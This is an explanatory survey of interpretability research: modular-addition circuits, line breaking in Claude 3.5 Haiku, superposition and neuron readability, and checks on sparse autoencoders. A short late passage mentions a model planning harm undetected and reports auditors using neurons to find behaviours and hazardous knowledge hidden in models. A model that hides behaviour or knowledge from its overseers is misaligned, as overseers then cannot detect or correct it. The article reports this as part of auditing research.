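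The extra factor distinguishes the two procedures. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for 75%. In a standard transformer, the score of the right answer depended little on a − b, as the clock formula predicts. Gradually strengthening the attention switched networks fairly abruptly from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

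Many networks fit neither description. Zhong and colleagues applied a strict test for circles, and only 34% of their one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12% of deeper ones passed. Some of the others had put the numbers on a line or on a looping curve in three dimensions, and nobody analysed these in detail. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across seven studies of modular addition, but the figures from Zhong's study make it look less universal.

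Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that the clock and the pizza were different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and plotted what enters the neurons. If a network adds angles, every combined point should lie on the rim of the circle. In both networks the points filled a disc, as averages do. The group found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the pure clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

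The dispute is about the middle of the calculation. Both sides agree that the numbers start on circles and that the logits end as sums of cos(w(a + b − c)). In the original explanation, attention heads perform a multiplication between these two stages, which was its least obvious claim. Zhong and colleagues' tests found a difference between their two networks, so the question is whether it is large enough to count as a second algorithm.

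McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, answer by describing the networks more abstractly. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a large modular problem into small ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, but each neuron fires only for answers within an arc of its own circle. This narrows down the possibilities much as a remainder does, and arcs from several circles together single out one answer.

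This template makes a prediction. McCracken and colleagues prove that if m randomly chosen frequencies count equally, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead of 0.1 per frequency, four frequencies are enough at n = 113, and twelve are enough for a modulus ten thousand times as large. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of n.

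McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. By that standard the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, but anyone editing a network's weights would still need to know which version it used. Even with the template, they don't know why some one-layer networks without trainable embeddings learn all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, while adding an embedding or a second layer cuts this to a handful.

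The choice of mathematical tool can also make a network look much messier than it is. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers took this to mean that they worked in some less readable way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the network multiplies by adding logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The kind of network also seems to matter little. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers given as pictures.

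### One network, two explanations

Researchers disagreed more sharply over a related task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single one. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to predict that single rearrangement from the other two. Combining rearrangements in this way is a group operation, and so is modular addition.

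Chughtai and colleagues interpreted their network using representations, which assign each rearrangement a matrix so that combining two rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure reduces to the clock. The network's weights contained such matrices, and two functions built from them accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Keeping only those two functions lowered the loss on unseen pairs by 70%.

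In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up and reached a different explanation. They noticed that most neurons receive only a few different values, and that rearrangements in the same family, called a coset, give the same value. All the rearrangements that send 1 to 5, for instance, form one coset. In their example, a neuron gets one number from each input. The first depends on where one rearrangement sends 1, and the second on which place the other sends to 5. If the places match, the numbers cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If they don't, this neuron or a partner with the signs reversed becomes active, and the network can rule out every answer that sends 1 to 5.

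Both teams supported their explanations with experiments on the network. Stander and colleagues found it sobering that two groups could study such a simple, well-understood problem and disagree. The disagreement is an example of a wider difficulty, that several explanations can fit the same network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had each seen part of the structure. A network trained on rearrangements of four objects contained four points at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. These rotations and reflections are the matrices Chughtai's team had found. The rearrangements that send a given corner to the same place form one of the cosets Stander's team had found. For five objects,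 there are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

They tested this with proof instead of altering the networks further. A correct explanation should make it possible to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the explanation, checks that one, and calculates how much the real network could differ from it. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on five objects. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. A similar program based on cosets alone could not guarantee any accuracy for any of the networks.

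For about half the networks, the new program couldn't guarantee anything either. Many of these departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires. All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so only the failed proofs revealed these departures. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been working as the coset explanation describes, and got similar results. A successful intervention may therefore fit several explanations, although a failed one can refute an explanation. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the bounds may simply be too cautious.

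### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

Researchers chose modular addition as a task because they already understood it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, instead studies how the company's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line. The model learned to do this from ordinary text.

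Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width, as in old emails and computer code, so predicting the next token includes predicting line breaks. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, each standing for a word or part of a word, with no indication of how many letters it has. In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit with its space and full stop, and Haiku predicts a line break.

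To do this, it needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line width and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found all three in its activations. They started with a second network trained to rewrite Haiku's activations as a few active features out of ten million. Ten of these features responded to position in the line. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Features for later positions were active over wider ranges.

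The ten features are stretches of a single curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points in a space with many dimensions. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the points. The points form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions.

A curve like this is a compromise between using many dimensions and using one. If every count had its own direction, Haiku would need 150 dimensions for one small task. If all the counts lay along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish or the largest would need enormous activations. Bending the line through six dimensions keeps neighbours apart without making any activation very large. As two counts move apart, their points become less alike, then somewhat more alike again, as on a coiled spring whose loops pass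 near one another. Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where near neighbours attracted each other and all other pairs repelled. So the shape seems to follow from packing many ordered values into a few dimensions, whether or not any text is involved.

A linear formula fitted to the activations misses the curve, even though it explains 98.5% of the variation in the character count. On its own, that result might suggest that Haiku stores the count as a single quantity. The formula works because a straight line can approximate a gentle spiral, but it doesn't show the form in which the later layers use the count.

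### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current line's count. An attention head sets how strongly it attends to an earlier token by multiplying the activations at both positions by weights and measuring how well the results line up. In boundary heads, the weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

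On an ordinary circle, the match between a count at angle θ and a width at angle φ would be cos(θ − φ + s), where the weights fix the shift s. This peaks when the width exceeds the count by a set amount. The addition network scores its answers in much the same way. Representing the count and the width as single numbers would not work, because their product keeps growing with both and has no peak where they nearly agree.

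The rotation is visible in the weights. Before it, the best-matching count and width have a similarity of only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. After the boundary head's weights have acted, the similarity is close to 1, and the best match is between a count and a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer shows almost no pattern.

A single boundary head gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has several, each with a different shift, and their sum distinguishes all the relevant distances. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

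The count is an estimate. Attention heads in the first layer roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, then adjust for long and short tokens. One head indicates 5 to 20 characters while it attends to the line break, and about 40 once the line break is out of its range. Five such heads together predict the count fairly well. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more accurate, but it is still typically off by about five characters.

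### Testing the account of line breaking

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions that hold the character count, Haiku's predictions became much worse where a line break came next but hardly changed elsewhere. They deleted six random dimensions for comparison. In the aluminum example, they also replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, and Haiku's prediction of a line break changed to match. Both tests gave similar results for the two dimensions that hold the number of characters remaining.

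They also tested a kind of visual illusion. They had noticed that in listings of code changes, the counting heads also attend to the marker @@, after which it can make sense to restart the count. When they put @@ into the aluminum sentence, where it means nothing, and kept the line the same length, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the line break. Most of 180 other character pairs had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or separators, and many of them also drew the heads' attention.

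This is better evidence than deletion alone, because the mechanism correctly predicted a specific mistake that nobody would expect from Haiku's usual behaviour, and the prediction could easily have failed. The evidence doesn't rule out every other explanation, and the replacement experiments concerned a single sentence.

The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, from Astral Codex Ten, uses the study to argue against the claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors. It distinguishes the goal that shaped a system from the way the system works. The distinction clearly holds for line breaking, because predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, yet the procedure that training produced for it involves curves and rotations. It is unclear whether Haiku has equally orderly procedures for harder tasks. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the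 line-breaking procedure is so clear partly because Haiku is so good at the task.

### Place cells, boundary cells and character counts

Some biological neurons encode position in a similar way. Place cells become active when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, and boundary cells when it is at a particular distance from a wall. Gurnee and colleagues compare place cells with Haiku's character-count features, and boundary cells with its features for the approaching end of a line. In each case, units with overlapping ranges together cover a continuous quantity. Haiku's ranges also widen as the count rises, much as biological neurons that respond to number have wider ranges for larger numbers.

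The researchers call the analogies imperfect, and they don't claim that the @@ trick works like an optical illusion in people. The brain and the language model encode a quantity in similar ways, but that gives little reason to think the encodings arose in similar ways, particularly as the simulated points on a sphere formed a similar curve without any learning. The similarity may just reflect that both have to represent many values with limited resources.

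### How complete the two accounts are

Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition covers every stage from the embeddings to the logits, in enough detail that someone could write a working network from it. They could replace most of the network with formulas and check the result on all 12,769 possible input pairs. However, they left 79 neurons without a good formula, and the middle of the calculation is still in dispute.

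Gurnee and colleagues explain line breaking as a series of steps, each only partly understood, within a far larger network. They studied how attention heads build up the count, but not the ordinary neurons, whose effect on it is about a quarter as large. They don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, though it might use the maximum or a weighted average. They also didn't study what Haiku does when the width varies or when its count is uncertain. The flat boundary is only part of the final decision, because many words take more than one token. Nor did they work out how Haiku predicts "aluminum", though the decision depends on that word's length.

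The way the researchers reached this explanation also makes it hard to know how many similar ones remain to be found. They first tried fitting simple formulas to the activations and got almost nowhere, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The list of features gave them a starting point, but it split the curve into ten pieces, and they understood what each piece did only after testing the pieces on specially prepared text. They recognised the curve because they already knew which quantity to plot along it, and nobody knows of such a quantity for most of what a language model does.

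## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Researchers who don't know which quantity to look for can start with a single neuron and see what activates it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. *Zoom In* describes neurons in it that respond to curves, dog heads and cars. Another neuron was harder to describe because it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers considered whether these had something subtle in common and decided that they didn't. Images generated to strongly activate the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

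A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and this one became the standard example. Such neurons make a network harder to read because a high activation could mean a cat or a car, and every weight leading out of the neuron affects what the network does with both.

*Zoom In* also proposed a reason for such neurons. In one circuit, a neuron that detected cars was strongly connected to several neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons, which would free other neurons for other features, and they called this superposition. Later layers could still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appeared together.

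### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has only two neurons to represent three features: cats, cars and printed text. Each feature is assigned an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120° between any two arrows. The cat arrow is (0.5, 0.866), the car arrow is (0.5, −0.866) and the text arrow is (−1, 0). The activations of the two neurons are the sum of the arrows for the features in the picture. These neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative.

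A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's arrow and adding the results. For a picture of a cat, the score for "cat" is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. The score for "car" is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.866 × 0.866 = −0.5, and the score for "text" is also −0.5. A ReLU then turns the negative scores into zeros, which leaves a score of 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other two.

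| In the picture | Activations | Scores for cat, car, text | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5, 0.866 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | 0.5, −0.866 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cat and car | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and text | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, both come back at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as for a picture with none of them. So superposition works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If cats and cars each appear independently in one picture in a hundred, they appear together in one in ten thousand. Larger networks can also fit many more arrows that are nearly perpendicular, which interfere with each other much less than these three do.

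The first neuron in this example responds equally to cats and cars, much like the one in InceptionV1, but cats and cars are unrelated here. Rotating all three arrows by 120° would make the same neuron respond equally to cars and text without changing any score. If real networks are like this, which features share a neuron is mostly accidental. The network could be orderly and its features could have clear functions, but nobody could see this by looking at individual neurons.

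### Sparse autoencoders

If features are arrows that don't line up with the neurons, researchers have to find the arrows first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to do this. It takes the list of activations a from one place in the original network, converts it into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild a from f:

f = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = Df + d

E and D are tables of weights, and c and d are biases. Each column of D is the arrow for one feature. Training makes the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

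‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to rebuild each input's activations from only a few of them, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. In the example with two neurons, an SAE with three features could learn the three arrows and represent (0.5, 0.866) with the "cat" feature alone. It would do worse on a picture with both a cat and a car, where the activations are (1, 0). If it read the features back as in the table, it would rebuild those activations as (0.5, 0).

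The approach looked very promising in 2023, when Anthropic tried it on a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The median SAE feature scored 12 on a 14-point scale for how well a person could interpret it, while the median neuron scored 0.

But an SAE is only an approximation, and its errors can be serious. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. SAEs also find interpretable-looking features in networks with random weights. And as the study of line breaking found, a list of features can split one continuous curve into ten pieces. These drawbacks might be acceptable if networks were tangled, but not if the neurons were readable all along.

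### Cammarata changes his mind

Nick Cammarata helped find both the cat and car neuron and the circuit with cars and dogs. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the others had misread them. He presented the 26,000-word essay as a working hypothesis, but its reception was less cautious. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

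Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Zoom In* had ruled out a shared feature of this kind. Almost any two objects have some shape in common, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence. Better tests are whether the neuron also responds to the V on objects that are neither cats nor cars, and whether it responds less to a cat whose V is hidden.

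His argument about the other example is stronger. Superposition requires something later in the network to recover the car feature from the dog neurons, and Cammarata says that nothing does. He also says that it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second. This leaves superposition without its original evidence, though it may still occur elsewhere.

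Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows during training the way a branch grows side branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step in its history makes sense.

Linguists make a similar distinction between words. "Crane" means a bird and a machine because people named the machine after the bird, while "bat" means an animal and a club by coincidence. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings are like "crane". But a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so the idea needs a limit. Watching a neuron develop during training provides one, because the intermediate steps must actually occur. Cammarata retrained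 InceptionV1's original design, followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, and saw their responses spread to related subjects.

The last layer of the original network had almost no interpretable neurons. He blames this on architectural problems that made the late layers overflow, and on weak tools that made them look even worse. He also changed the design, keeping the same size and training data but adding improvements that engineers have since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new network, he found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

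Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that neurons in a smaller network should each respond to more unrelated things, because there are fewer neurons available. He reports that they became coarser instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. This result is more informative than the 99%, because the test could have supported superposition but didn't. It applies directly only to this family of image networks, and it depends on a judgement about which things count as related.

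### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He calls each sign of a neuron's activation a pole, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

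These figures are much higher than those from 2023. Anthropic's median score was 0, and OpenAI, in a project that Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the three results come from different networks and tests.

| | Network | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A small transformer with one layer | A person rated how well each neuron could be interpreted | Median of 0 out of 14 |
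| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 described each neuron, then predicted its activations from the description | About 1.7% scored well |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | An audit counted the main jobs of each neuron pole | About 90% had one |

The networks differ by several years of progress and, in Anthropic's case, by many layers. The tools have also improved, and researchers can now use AI agents to run experiments on each neuron. The difference in criteria may matter most. OpenAI's test required a description good enough to predict when a neuron would activate and how strongly. A neuron with one main function can still fail that test if its weaker activations are hard to predict.

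Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the newer figure. A neuron that detects recipes when positive and tax law when negative counts as two clean poles, although it might have been called polysemantic in the older studies. If 90% of poles detect only one thing and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in only about 81% of neurons.

Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers are imprecise. They depend on how many weak activations are included, and on whether similar idioms in two languages are treated as one thing or two. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool attributed some "unrelated jobs" to it, but often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. He included a single percentage because early readers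 wanted one, and he warns against making much of it.

Nobody can therefore say how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from cleaner networks and how much from better tools or easier criteria. Repeating OpenAI's test on Qwen3-32B, or the new audit on GPT-2 XL, would help separate these causes.

### Measuring what neurons do

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. So most of the experts' contribution to the model's predictions comes from their strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

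Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by which parts of the network caused them and which parts used the result. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. They treat whether the texts that activate a neuron resemble one another as a separate, secondary question. They also concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were useful. Given a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because even a vague description like "medicine" would rule out most random text. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong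 activations could repair. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, looks at what neurons contribute to the output. A transformer neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled by a varying amount, to the residual stream, the running total that the layers read from and write to. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the subject is a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases, which an automated description of its inputs didn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or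 fewer of the cases they sampled.

This is good evidence against superposition in the neurons, but it may occur in the residual stream instead. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there because the need for compression is greater, and not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. All the layers share one residual stream, while each layer has its own neurons. The line-breaking study is consistent with this view, since Claude 3.5 Haiku represents 150 character counts in about six dimensions of its residual stream. Even if the neurons were readable, researchers would then still have to interpret the compressed signal that passes between neurons.

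The companion paper's 2.9% figure also comes from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by pseudonymous researchers, measured what share of their neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share was usually larger than Goodfire's 7.8%. Even for Goodfire's model, it was 12% when the researchers ranked all the active neurons together and included an expert that Goodfire had left untouched. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The researchers have not yet checked this in Goodfire's model and plan a separate test of the 90% claim.

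### Labelling a neuron and explaining a behaviour

Several researchers doubted that readable neurons would change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the modular addition study, found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

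The companion paper partly answers Potts, since it replaced a hunch about one model with measurements. It doesn't answer Hilton, whose 0.01% is compatible with Cammarata's 90% if understanding a network takes more than labelling its neurons. In the modular addition network, a researcher could accurately label most neurons with the frequency of their waves without learning how the network adds.

A large model also has many labels to combine. inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one label a second, reading the labels for a single token in the largest model would take more than three days. An explanation of one behaviour might need far fewer labels, since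 most of those neurons may be doing something else. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

Shone and Dunlap ran into the same difficulty with facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread out. This is more encouraging than if the neurons had been unreadable, but an explanation would still have to cover how they combine.

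Labels can also fail on the inputs that matter most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls that mechanistic interpretability was meant to explain problem behaviours and anticipate new ones, including in situations unlike the training data. A label based on ordinary text might not hold in such situations. For example, "counts characters since the last line break" would be a fair label for one of Haiku's attention heads, but nobody could tell from it that the marker @@ can disrupt the head.

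Landymore quotes a joke that the news was good enough to make even Yudkowsky lower his estimate of the risk of doom. But one of Yudkowsky's complaints in *AGI Ruin* was that researchers' graphs would not reveal a plan to kill people, and a list of labels wouldn't reveal one either.

Nanda's own team had already given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it would work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on those. By that standard, neurons have had mixed results so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped auditors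 find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how.

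## What interpretability tools report on random networks and on a known chip

Language models wrote many of the neuron descriptions in these studies, and they can write something plausible about almost any collection of text. A convincing description may reflect the network's weights, but it may also reflect patterns in the text, the tool that selected the feature, or the reader's readiness to see a pattern. Researchers can check for this by testing their tools on systems where they already know the answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a tool that finds learned structure in it is wrong. Engineers completely understand an old microprocessor, so a good tool should recover its design.

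Neuroscientists ran a check of this kind in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number that would pass by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 places with no real response will pass.

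*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes weak correlations like these. But a simple classifier trained on the random activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and that correction doesn't address this result. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a classifier can still learn from information that was already in the sentence, such as the word "terrible".

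### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried SAEs on random networks. They trained SAEs on five versions of the models in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread |
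| Re-randomised, without embeddings | They did the same, but kept the trained tables that turn tokens into embeddings and activations into predictions |
| Step 0 | They used the model's own starting weights, from before training |
| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred |

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it. The language model then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens had activated the feature. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The trained and random versions scored about the same, while the control scored much lower. In the largest model, the trained version's scores fell in the later layers. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of trained and random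 models about equally well by most measures.

One simple feature from a fully re-randomised model was active on the token "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its automatic description, that it responded to people or entities with authority over something, was wrong. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores based on such descriptions are hard to interpret because they depend on both the feature and the quality of its description.

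A random network can have a "Stark" feature because it still processes the same token in much the same way each time. Suppose the activations x are a sum of feature arrows, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the arrows and z lists how strongly each feature is present. If a layer multiplies x by a random table W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The arrows are now the columns of WD, but z hasn't changed. If the input contained few features, so does the output, and an SAE may be able to find them. With ReLUs this is only approximate, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of random networks with ReLUs also had structure SAEs could use, and were fairly sparse even when the inputs were structureless noise. Heap and colleagues don't know whether their main result comes mostly from structure in the text or from structure that the random layers add.

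The features from trained and random models do differ in a way that the scores miss. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it stayed low, and the features with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

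Defenders of SAEs made much the same point in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter noticed that the examples from random models were all single-token features, which are the easiest to describe. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on large SAEs, blamed the evaluation methods and was ready to bet that the features from random networks were much worse. Another reply quoted Anthropic's 2023 control experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. The experiment produced many features for single tokens such as "span" and "file", but the researchers couldn't make sense of the others. They concluded that training had created structure beyond what was in the text.

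Heap and colleagues now say much the same. Their revised paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, does not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Their result is still damaging, because researchers had used high average scores as evidence that SAEs find what a model has learned. The 95% score for neuron descriptions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B comes from a similar test, so on its own it shows little about learning. Goodfire's harder test, which used the descriptions to repair the model's predictions, is better evidence because a random network has no good predictions to repair.

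### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained three restricted versions of the SAE. In the first, the features' arrows stayed in their random starting directions. In the second, the weights of the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, stayed random, and training could change only the arrows and the thresholds for activity. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, the arrows could move, but each had to stay within about 37° of its starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

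The table gives results for one SAE design on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time.

| Test | Fully trained | Frozen arrows | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Success in editing facts | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

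In the editing test, Korznikov and colleagues replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The researchers also tested automatic descriptions of the features. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

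Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline came close on all of them. Across the two layers of Gemma and one layer of a Llama model that they tested, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

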